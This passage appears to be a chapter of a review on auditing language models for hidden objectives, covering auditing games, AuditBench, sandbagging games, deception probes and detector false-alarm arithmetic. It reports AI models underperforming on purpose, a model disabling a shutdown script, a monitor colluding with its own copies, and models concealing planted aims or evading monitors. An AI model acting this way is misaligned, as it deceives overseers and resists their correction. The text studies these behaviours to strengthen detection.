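The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning, but their contributions were hard to separate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data and failed with one trained on text that left out the synthetic documents. This makes sense, because if the passages used to interpret a feature describe an invented Oxford paper about reward models, the autoencoder is partly a roundabout way to search for incriminating documents.

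In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the auditing game with NLAs, which describe activations in words. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that contained none of the synthetic documents. The auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to identify the root cause, that the model had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just list odd behaviours.

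| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| Only the pretraining data, which held the synthetic documents | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then applied the NLA across the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions labelled the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting the chocolate to the other quirks.

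The NLA began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights had already been trained on the synthetic documents, an advantage that the phrase "without training data" can obscure. The advantage is fair because a developer can do the same with any model it owns, but an outside auditor without the weights could not.

The last row of the table shows that a good search can make internal tools unnecessary. Agents with only the pretraining data did better than agents with all the data, who assumed that the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. With only the pretraining data, agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

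The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The researchers chose one just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When NLAs were trained at the usual depth, two-thirds of the way through the model, their outputs mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor without that earlier work could easily have picked the wrong layer. Mentions of reward models also spiked about halfway through the NLA's training, and the researchers don't know why.

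The NLA mainly helped agents explain quirks they had already provoked, and did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found. The researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The change seems reasonable, but the result comes from one model with one hidden objective.

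### A benchmark on which black-box tools did best

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. One used only examples of the model hiding the behaviour, and the other also penalised confessions.

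An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With nothing but ordinary chat, it included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

- continuing raw text without the chat format, 58.0%
- writing the user's next message, 53.2%
- prefilling the model's answer, 51.6%

For each of these tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts, and the agent received all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

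The tools that used the model's internals included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, steering and the logit lens, which decodes an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. Their effect depended on how the researchers trained the model.

| Behaviour planted through | Confessions penalised? | Average effect of internal tools, compared with chat | Raw-text continuation with a second model |
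| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | No | +6.7 points | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Yes | −3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | No | Less than 1 point either way | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Yes | −3.8 points | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

Across the whole benchmark, the best black-box tool therefore beat chat by 22.5 points, while the average gain from internal tools was close to zero. The best internal tools were activation oracles and one form of steering. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

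Internal tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with either of two black-box tools.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the internal tools. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracles read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. That habit would be unlikely to show up in the model's activations on general prompts, and no internal tool helped the agent find it. *AuditBench* did not test NLAs, but in the NLA experiment the agent could provoke a quirk and then read the activations at that point.

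The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model wrote code that passed only the known test cases, and its sparse autoencoder features were related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A stronger investigator might narrow it, so the low scores do not show that the internal evidence was missing.

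Black-box tools can fail badly too. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that a set of standard black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom it favoured, although checking the training data did reveal suspicious examples.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means hiding a capability, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous skills. It is hard to detect because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that AISI ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team supplied five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password or an equivalent cue. To mislead the auditors, the red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double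 negatives.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
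| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a smaller model | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They probably exaggerated their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model. But their mistakes were serious. After the first phase, they concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

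Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural and the auditors found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. The probes, which the auditors had trained to tell whether a model was playing an honest or a dishonest character, gave clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tasks, but the auditors did not trust them enough to act on them. The probes also responded to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and they did not detect Oak's sandbagging. Internal evidence therefore worked better than the black-box methods on one of the two sandbaggers, but a game with five models is too small to show how large the advantage is in general.

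Training worked better than either. Fine-tuning on one correct solution to a task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers on that task. The auditors used this to catch Cedar, but ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges. In later tests, it raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging. A developer who only wants an accurate measure of a model's abilities may not need that proof.

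The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. Some of the most active features in the two sandbaggers related to errors, hedging and refusal. But the most active feature in the original Llama model on the same tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the model had not refused anything. Taylor and colleagues still disagree about whether the autoencoders would have helped.

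### A saboteur that did not hide

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a shortened version of Anthropic's pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026). They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. They did not train the saboteurs to evade an audit.

An automated agent called Petri held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence for each saboteur. The audit relied on what the models wrote and did, including their written reasoning, and did not use activations. It shows that some hidden aims can be found without internal methods, but it does not compare the two approaches.

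The automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report. Its summaries of single conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined them. If 10 of 2,100 conversations score 9 out of 10 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.03, which looks the same as a harmless model's. The researcher caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

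### An order of work for an auditor

These results suggest starting with broad, inexpensive methods and using internal tools to follow up on what they find.

1. Chat with the model before looking at any tool's output. In *AuditBench*, agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of them used their questions to test Petri's ideas.
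2. Run automated conversations on a large scale, and read the worst ones individually instead of relying on averages.
3. Try raw text, user messages and prefilled answers, and have another model write a wide variety of prompts.
4. Search the training data if it is available, including the pretraining data.
5. Provoke each quirk again and read the activations where it occurs, at more than one layer. Look for something that connects the quirks.
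6. Use each internal lead to predict a behaviour that nobody has seen yet, then test the prediction. Run the same tool on a model known to be harmless, to see how often it raises a false alarm.
7. If the model might be sandbagging, fine-tune it on one correct solution for each kind of task.
8. Have another auditor start from the beginning, without seeing the first auditor's theories.

An outside auditor may have to skip steps 4, 5 and 7, which need access that developers don't usually give.

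### How closely planted aims resemble natural ones

Researchers planted every hidden aim in these games. The model whose hidden aim was to score well with reward models had learned about their biases from documents that stated them outright. An aim that developed in ordinary training might come from many small influences, with no document that names it, which would make searching the training data much less useful. The way the aims were planted may also make some black-box methods look more effective than they would be on unplanted aims. In *AuditBench*, having a model continue raw text worked best on models trained with documents, which are themselves raw text.

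Planting an objective in a model can also make interpretability tools look more effective than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations. An objective that arises naturally could be spread more widely.

Tests on models with planted behaviours can also underestimate internal tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that both showed a planted behaviour 71% of the time. One chatted normally, while the other repeated itself even in ordinary conversation. The logit lens produced words related to the planted behaviour more often in the model that chatted normally. Across 19 small models, its success correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and with the quality of ordinary chat (0.61). If the same holds for larger models, some poor results for internal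 tools may be due to damage caused by planting the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by averaging the weights of the trained model, W₁, with those of the original, W₀:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

The model keeps the full planted behaviour at q = 1 and returns to the original at q = 0. A value in between can preserve most of the behaviour and repair much of the damage. Few earlier studies checked for such damage, so its effect on their results is hard to know.

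Sometimes the planted behaviour itself is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not have missed much. *AuditBench*'s main results come from the larger Llama versions, which it tested separately.

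The biggest difference between the models in these games and a model with a real motive may be how they conceal their aims. Cedar's training made it underperform automatically, so it did not have to decide when to do so. Taylor and colleagues note that a model with a real motive might need to reason about when and how to sandbag, which would give auditors something to find in its written reasoning or its activations. Such a model might also notice the audit and adapt, which would make it harder to catch than any of the models in these games.

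## Checking that the signal is true and adds something

An interpretability reading can be false, or it can be true but add nothing, if anyone who read the transcript carefully would have reached the same conclusion. Investigators studying a real model have no answer key, as they would in an auditing game, so they have to test each claim in other ways.

### Five checks on one claim

Activation readings suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had added a "No_macro_used" label to a script in order to mislead a grader. Such readings often contain false claims, so an investigator who wanted to rely on this one could check it as follows:

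1. Try the method on a planted case. Train one model to add false labels to fool a grader and another to add them out of habit. See whether someone who has only the readings can tell the two models apart.
2. Test the cause. Suppress the model's representation of the grader and count how often it still writes the false label. Then suppress random directions by the same amount, in case any disturbance has the same effect.
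3. Run a control set. Take readings from scripts that the model labelled honestly. If the grader appears in those just as often, its presence doesn't explain the false label.
4. Give a second team the best black-box methods, with the same transcripts, working hours and computing budget, and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.
5. Predict some behaviour that nobody has looked at yet. If the model wants to fool a grader, it should add the false label more often when the prompt mentions an automatic checker than when the prompt rules one out.

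Anthropic ran a causal test of this kind when it suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% on existing tests, and that suppressing test awareness raised it to roughly 8%.

In other cases, black-box methods are enough. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems, even when it was asked in the prompt to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers added an instruction that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. They had planned to use internal methods only if simpler ones failed, so they stopped there.

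An auditor can measure how much internal access helps by adding it in steps. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this for lie detection, giving probes the network's hidden state at more and more depths. It also tests each probe on kinds of lie absent from its training data, because a probe may have learned to recognise only one kind.

Interpretability tools also need to be checked. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) test autoencoders on artificial data whose true features are known and compare them with random baselines. If a random set of directions yields equally convincing features, a convincing feature is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something real.

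### False alarms when bad cases are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose a developer scans a million transcripts, of which 10 are bad, with a detector that catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It flags 9 bad transcripts and about 10,000 good ones. In general,

share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of transcripts that are bad, t is the share of bad ones that the detector catches, and f is the share of good ones that it wrongly flags. Here the result is 0.09%.

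The developer could run a second detector of the same quality on the flagged transcripts. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it keeps about 8 of the 9 bad transcripts and 100 of the 10,000 good ones.

| Checks that a transcript must fail | Flags left | Bad transcripts among them | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 10,009 | 9 | 0.09% |
| Two, with independent errors | 108 | 8 | 7.5% |
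| Three, with independent errors | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Two, when the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 5,008 | 8 | 0.16% |

Each independent check multiplies the odds that a flagged transcript is bad by t/f, which is 90 here. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000, so after one check about one flagged transcript in 1,100 is bad. One check therefore can't make a flag trustworthy, but it can help people decide what to read.

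Comparing whole models doesn't require trusting individual flags, but it works only for common faults. If 1% of a model's transcripts were bad, this detector would flag about 18,900 of a million transcripts, compared with 10,000 for a clean model. If only 10 were bad, it would flag about 9 more than for a clean model, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 100.

Real searches can be far larger. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases, as it reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. If that review had wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would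 have had about 9,200 to read. Anthropic's original, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and a more accurate detector would not have helped with transcripts it never received.

The arithmetic also depends on measuring the error rates correctly. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined a well-known deception probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. After correcting a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, they found that the probe caught 73.2%.

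Very low false-alarm rates take a lot of data to establish. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, because a detector with that rate would raise none about 5% of the time. If two independent detectors each have a 1% false-alarm rate, both should flag the same harmless transcript one time in 10,000. To show that the joint rate is no higher than that, a developer would need about 30,000 harmless transcripts with no joint false alarms. Those transcripts would also have to resemble the ones the detectors will be used on.

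### Why a second check is seldom independent

A harmless transcript that triggers a false alarm in one detector often has an odd feature that will trigger one in another. For example, two coding sessions about designing evaluations raised false alarms in the NLA readings, and a probe for test awareness could easily flag them too. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, adding it barely helps, as the last row of the table shows.

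The scores of Johnston and colleagues' activation detectors were closely correlated, which suggests that two detectors that read the same activations are especially likely to err on the same inputs.

Detectors can also miss the same bad cases. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which Fornasiere and colleagues built activation oracles from two versions of a language model, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle under-detected the fixation of the model it came from but could still detect the other one. The pattern recurred in 20 models that each had a secret word.

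This matters because developers often build such tools from the model they want to examine. A natural language autoencoder might have the same weakness, although starting as a copy of the model seems to have helped it in the auditing game about reward models. Two detectors that each miss 10% of bad cases would together miss 1% if their misses were independent and a developer investigated every alarm from either one. If they had the same blind spot, they would still miss 10%.

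Black-box monitors can have this problem too. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) describes a monitor that its researchers trained to collude with copies of itself. The monitor judged nearly all transcripts accurately, but it always passed its own transcripts when they gave help with biological weapons, and it recognised them without a label. A second copy of this monitor would confirm all these mistakes.

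A probe and a monitor that reads written reasoning use different evidence, so they are more likely to make different errors than two detectors that use the same evidence. But if the probe's training labels came from that monitor, the probe may have learned the monitor's mistakes. The best way to check for shared errors is to run both detectors on the same harmless and planted cases and count how many both get wrong.

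### When nobody knows what the model believes

Planted cases and control sets need correct labels. For deception, the right label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

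Much misleading behaviour is simpler than that. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of behaviour apart by changing the circumstances. For example, a dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden, whether or not it needs to go out. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doubts it, it is probably following a habit rather than trying to influence what the owner thinks.

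The label can be unclear even when the behaviour looks sinister. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this concealment, or it might have acquired a reflex for writing harsher summaries about some people. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely in such a narrow setting, but they can't be sure without further investigation. Until we know which it was, we can't tell whether a deception detector that doesn't flag the summaries has failed.

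Role-play creates another ambiguity. Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario, and the model may treat this as an instruction to play a character. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so that its false answer is sincere. This affects a common way of labelling lies, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* uses. An answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it judges correctly in another context. The correct answer shows what the model believed in that other context, but the model may have believed something different when it gave the false answer.

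Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems, such as detecting false statements instead of deceptive intent, or taking labels from the model's written reasoning. They find all of them useful but insufficient. They think written reasoning gives sound labels for current models but may not for future ones.

#### Lies with some evidence of belief

Cooney and colleagues at AISI tried to build better test cases. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might have learned to produce the sentence automatically.

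They then trained 13 models that reason openly about a hidden belief but deny it in their answers. For example, one model believes that the user is a woman. When it translates a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine "allée". But if asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does so. The belief also affected tasks outside the training, which is better evidence of a real belief than a memorised denial would be.

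The researchers compared four lie detectors: a language model that judged the written reasoning, a detector based on the probabilities the tested model gave to its answers, and two activation probes. They trained one of the probes, a new one called Did-You-Lie, on conversations that included a follow-up question about lying. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

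| Detector | Balanced accuracy on the 13 trained models |
| --- | --- |
| Judge of written reasoning | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.65 |
| Two earlier detectors, one using activations and one using answer probabilities | 0.52 and 0.50 |

When prompts told the original models to lie, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, prompted lies also tended to be easier to detect in more capable models. A developer who tested these detectors only on prompted lies would therefore have been far too optimistic about them.

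The judge's lead is partly an artefact, since Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning, which is what the judge reads. They point out that this circularity is hard to avoid, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can build test cases only from lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting, so the test can't measure how well a method detects lies that leave no trace in any setting.

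How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has goal G". They consider the strong hope well out of reach and the weak one still plausible. If the probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 came from equal error rates on lies and honest answers, it would wrongly flag 35% of honest answers, or about 350,000 in a million. Such a probe could help an auditor compare a few suspicious answers, but it would be no use for finding ten bad transcripts among a million.

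### What internal evidence adds to ordinary methods

Marks offers a rule of thumb for when to try interpretability. If people can readily provoke a fault and recognise it in a model's behaviour, ordinary training can probably fix it, and interpretability is unlikely to do better. His examples include flattery and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Interpretability has a better chance where people can't judge the behaviour or can't collect the data that would reveal the fault. For example, if every X-ray with pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another, a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. More varied data is the obvious remedy, but collecting it might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. Even then, Marks advises looking for better data first.

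The rule seems right, but it is hard to know when it applies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is difficult to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to game the companies' alignment tests. In the second case, a fault that seemed observable and fixed remains, but the tests no longer reveal it.

Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders fits the rule. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts from users with harmful intent. They expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to ignore accidental patterns and so perform better on unfamiliar data. To test this, they held back some datasets and jailbreaks from training.

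An ordinary linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

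This result counts against sparse autoencoders, but not against internal evidence in general, because the linear probe also reads activations. The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a closing bracket, that a classifier could have exploited. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. They suspect they could have found the differences without autoencoders, given more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods do about as well at finding spurious correlations.

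One objection is that the experiment tested the wrong idea. It tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and there was never much reason to think they would. By Marks's rule, we should expect ordinary methods to win when labelled examples are plentiful.

The DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 it announced a wider change of direction. It now measures progress on tasks with a clear score, tries the simplest method first and compares each new method with strong alternatives. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites the work on Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, where simple steering was more effective than more complex methods. The team still regards autoencoders as powerful for finding things nobody has thought to look for, but it thinks building a dataset works better when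 researchers already know what they want to study.

Critics worry about how such comparisons affect the field. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers put in the extra effort of looking inside a model but then have to compete with black-box methods that don't require it, so research survives if it wins the comparison, whether or not it produces any understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind announcement doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, and expects a focus on near-term impact to steer people away from important discoveries. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may sometimes lead to larger breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

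This dispute is about how to choose research projects. An investigator deciding about a particular model needs to know whether the internal evidence improves the decision, and comparing methods separately may not show that. An internal method that performs worse on its own could still be valuable if it makes different mistakes. The DeepMind team lists evidence with uncorrelated errors among interpretability's particular strengths, but the support for this is mixed so far. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no way of combining autoencoder probes with simpler ones that consistently beat combinations of the simpler ones alone.

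FAR.AI makes the strongest case for monitoring a model's internals. Its researchers argue that a black-box monitor must be both trustworthy and capable enough to supervise the model, and that it may find no evidence if the model always denies its secret goal. They trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having a hidden goal. It kept denying this under aggressive questioning and confessed only when given a password. The example supports their point that questioning a model may reveal nothing, but a monitor that counted words in physics answers could have found the habit. Their more general argument, that activations can reveal knowledge a model doesn't express, is plausible, but the results of Cooney and colleagues show that current probes are far from doing this reliably.

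### Whether internal evidence can persuade

A developer whose internal methods are sound and show that a model is dangerous may still have to convince people who don't understand those methods to delay or withdraw a product. Redwood Research doubts that people would respond strongly if a trustworthy internal tool reported that an action would have terrible consequences and was unlikely to be an accident, but they couldn't understand why even after an explanation. It doubts this however good the theory and experiments behind the tool are. It also doubts that people would respond strongly to evidence that a deception probe reacts more when the model gets a fake chance to escape.

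Redwood still sees several uses for such evidence:

- Internal methods can help investigators find an input on which the model does something plainly bad. The search must not be too aggressive, because with enough effort it may be possible to make any model look misaligned.
- Staff who trust the evidence can tighten their own precautions.
- A company could commit in advance to act on a particular result, so that it would not have to win the argument afterwards.
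- If a model has already sabotaged some research, its internals could help show whether it meant to, though Redwood expects them to carry only minor or moderate weight.

One reader replied that interpretability researchers should take this as a challenge to explain their results well enough for the relevant people to understand why a suspicious probe reading is alarming. Cooney and colleagues give a deeper reason for wanting internal evidence. A single dangerous action may be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to happen again. Evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect more harm. Behavioural evidence may be necessary to persuade people, but it can leave open whether the model is likely to do more harm, which is what they most need to know.

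Outsiders also need enough information to check the evidence. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if they have to rely on opaque judgement, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A developer could publish an interpretability signal's false-alarm rate on a control set, its results on planted cases and the performance of the best black-box alternative.

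Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that outside checking is still far from complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both undetected and present across most situations. The argument rests partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment, and one limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might recognise tests.

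METR did not independently test the internal evidence in its review of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could assess Anthropic's reasoning, but could not rerun a probe or take readings from a control set. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators, and METR expects its future reviews to be on different terms.

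## Whether acting on the signal makes behaviour good

A developer who trusts a finding that a model relies on a forbidden feature still has to choose among four main responses.

| Response | What the developer does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject the model | Trains another candidate and tests that one | Only works if some candidates are good |
| Repair the training data | Finds and corrects the examples that taught the fault | The right data may be impossible to find or collect |
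| Remove the feature | Switches it off inside the model, during training or afterwards | The model may find a substitute |
| Penalise the signal | Adds the signal to the quantity that training minimises | The signal may fall while the fault remains |

### Choosing among finished models

Suppose 20% of candidate models are bad, meaning that they rely on a forbidden feature. A filter catches 80% of the bad models and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 candidates, it keeps 4 of the 20 bad models and 72 of the 80 good ones, so about 5% of the models it keeps (4 of 76) are bad. In general,

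share of kept models that are bad = π(1 − t) / (π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

where π is the share of candidates that are bad, t is the filter's catch rate and f is its false-alarm rate.

Selection can't make up for a training method that mostly produces bad models. If 90% of the candidates were bad, the same filter would keep 18 bad models and 9 good ones, so two-thirds of the models it kept would be bad.

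The calculation also assumes that whether one candidate is bad is independent of whether the others are, but models trained with the same data and methods tend to share faults. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the developer's training recipe produces only bad models, and an 80% chance that it produces only good ones. If the filter's errors are independent from one model to the next, even the bad recipe gets a model through after five attempts on average. A developer who retrains until a model passes will therefore end up with a bad one 20% of the time, the same as with no filter. The developer should instead treat failures as evidence about the recipe. After three failures in a row, the chance that the recipe is bad is above 99%, and the developer should change it.

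Selection can also become a slow form of training if a developer keeps the best-scoring models, uses the scores to choose the next settings and repeats this for many rounds. This puts much less pressure on the signal than millions of weight updates would, but it is still a reason to hold back a different check until the end.

Developers can learn from the models they reject. Redwood Research points out that researchers can use a detector to test ways of preventing misalignment, and that this becomes more useful as the detector becomes more robust. FAR.AI similarly argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that with reliable lie detection, developers would no longer have to solve alignment at the first attempt, because they could find failures during evaluation and correct them.

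### Repairing the data or removing the feature

When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, internal readings led Anthropic's researchers to mismatched examples in the training data. Correcting such examples addresses the cause of the fault. The signal can still be used to check the repair, because training doesn't reward the model for lowering it. The approach fails when no particular example is at fault. For example, every ambiguous biography of a female nurse is labelled correctly, but the data lacks male nurses.

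Removing the feature requires no new data. SHIFT repaired the profession classifier this way, but the language model beneath the classifier stayed frozen. A network whose weights are all still being trained could rebuild the removed information, in this case gender, somewhere else.

Researchers introduced two methods in 2025 that intervene during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning deletes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the new task without them. Preventative steering instead pushes the activations towards the unwanted trait during training, so the weights need to change less in that direction. The developer removes the push when training ends.

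How well these methods work depends on what else the model could learn from the data. In the nurse data, gender and profession both predict the label, so the model can still use profession once gender is removed. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (the company's case for using interpretability in training) describes a less favourable case, in which a model trains on maths text written in the voice of a pirate, so every example teaches both the maths and the voice. According to Goodfire, simply deleting the pirate directions from each weight update fails because the model learns another way to represent the style.

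### Putting the signal into the training objective

The fourth response changes what training minimises:

L = task loss + λS

Here S is the signal, such as a probe's score for deception, and λ sets how much it counts. Training changes the weights in whatever way lowers L. The model can stop relying on the forbidden feature, or it can keep relying on it in a form that the detector doesn't pick up. Both reduce S, and nothing in the objective favours the first.

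The filter's 80% catch rate no longer applies, because researchers measured it on models that had not been trained to pass, and this training produces models that do. Suppose the penalty repairs a share r of the 20 bad models in every 100 and teaches the rest only to pass, and that all the good models pass too. The share of bad models is then 20% × (1 − r).

| Share of bad models truly repaired | Bad models among those that pass |
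| --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 74% | 5%, the same as with the filter |
| 90% | 2% |

So a penalty can do better than a filter or much worse. The developer can't use the signal to determine which row applies, because every model now passes.

A second detector that played no part in training could help. If half of the bad models remain and the new detector still has the original error rates, 2 bad models and 81 good ones pass, which lowers the bad share to 2.4%. If it has most of the same blind spots as the first detector and catches only 20% of the remaining bad models, the share is 9%, hardly better than before.

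### Image models that were right for the right reasons

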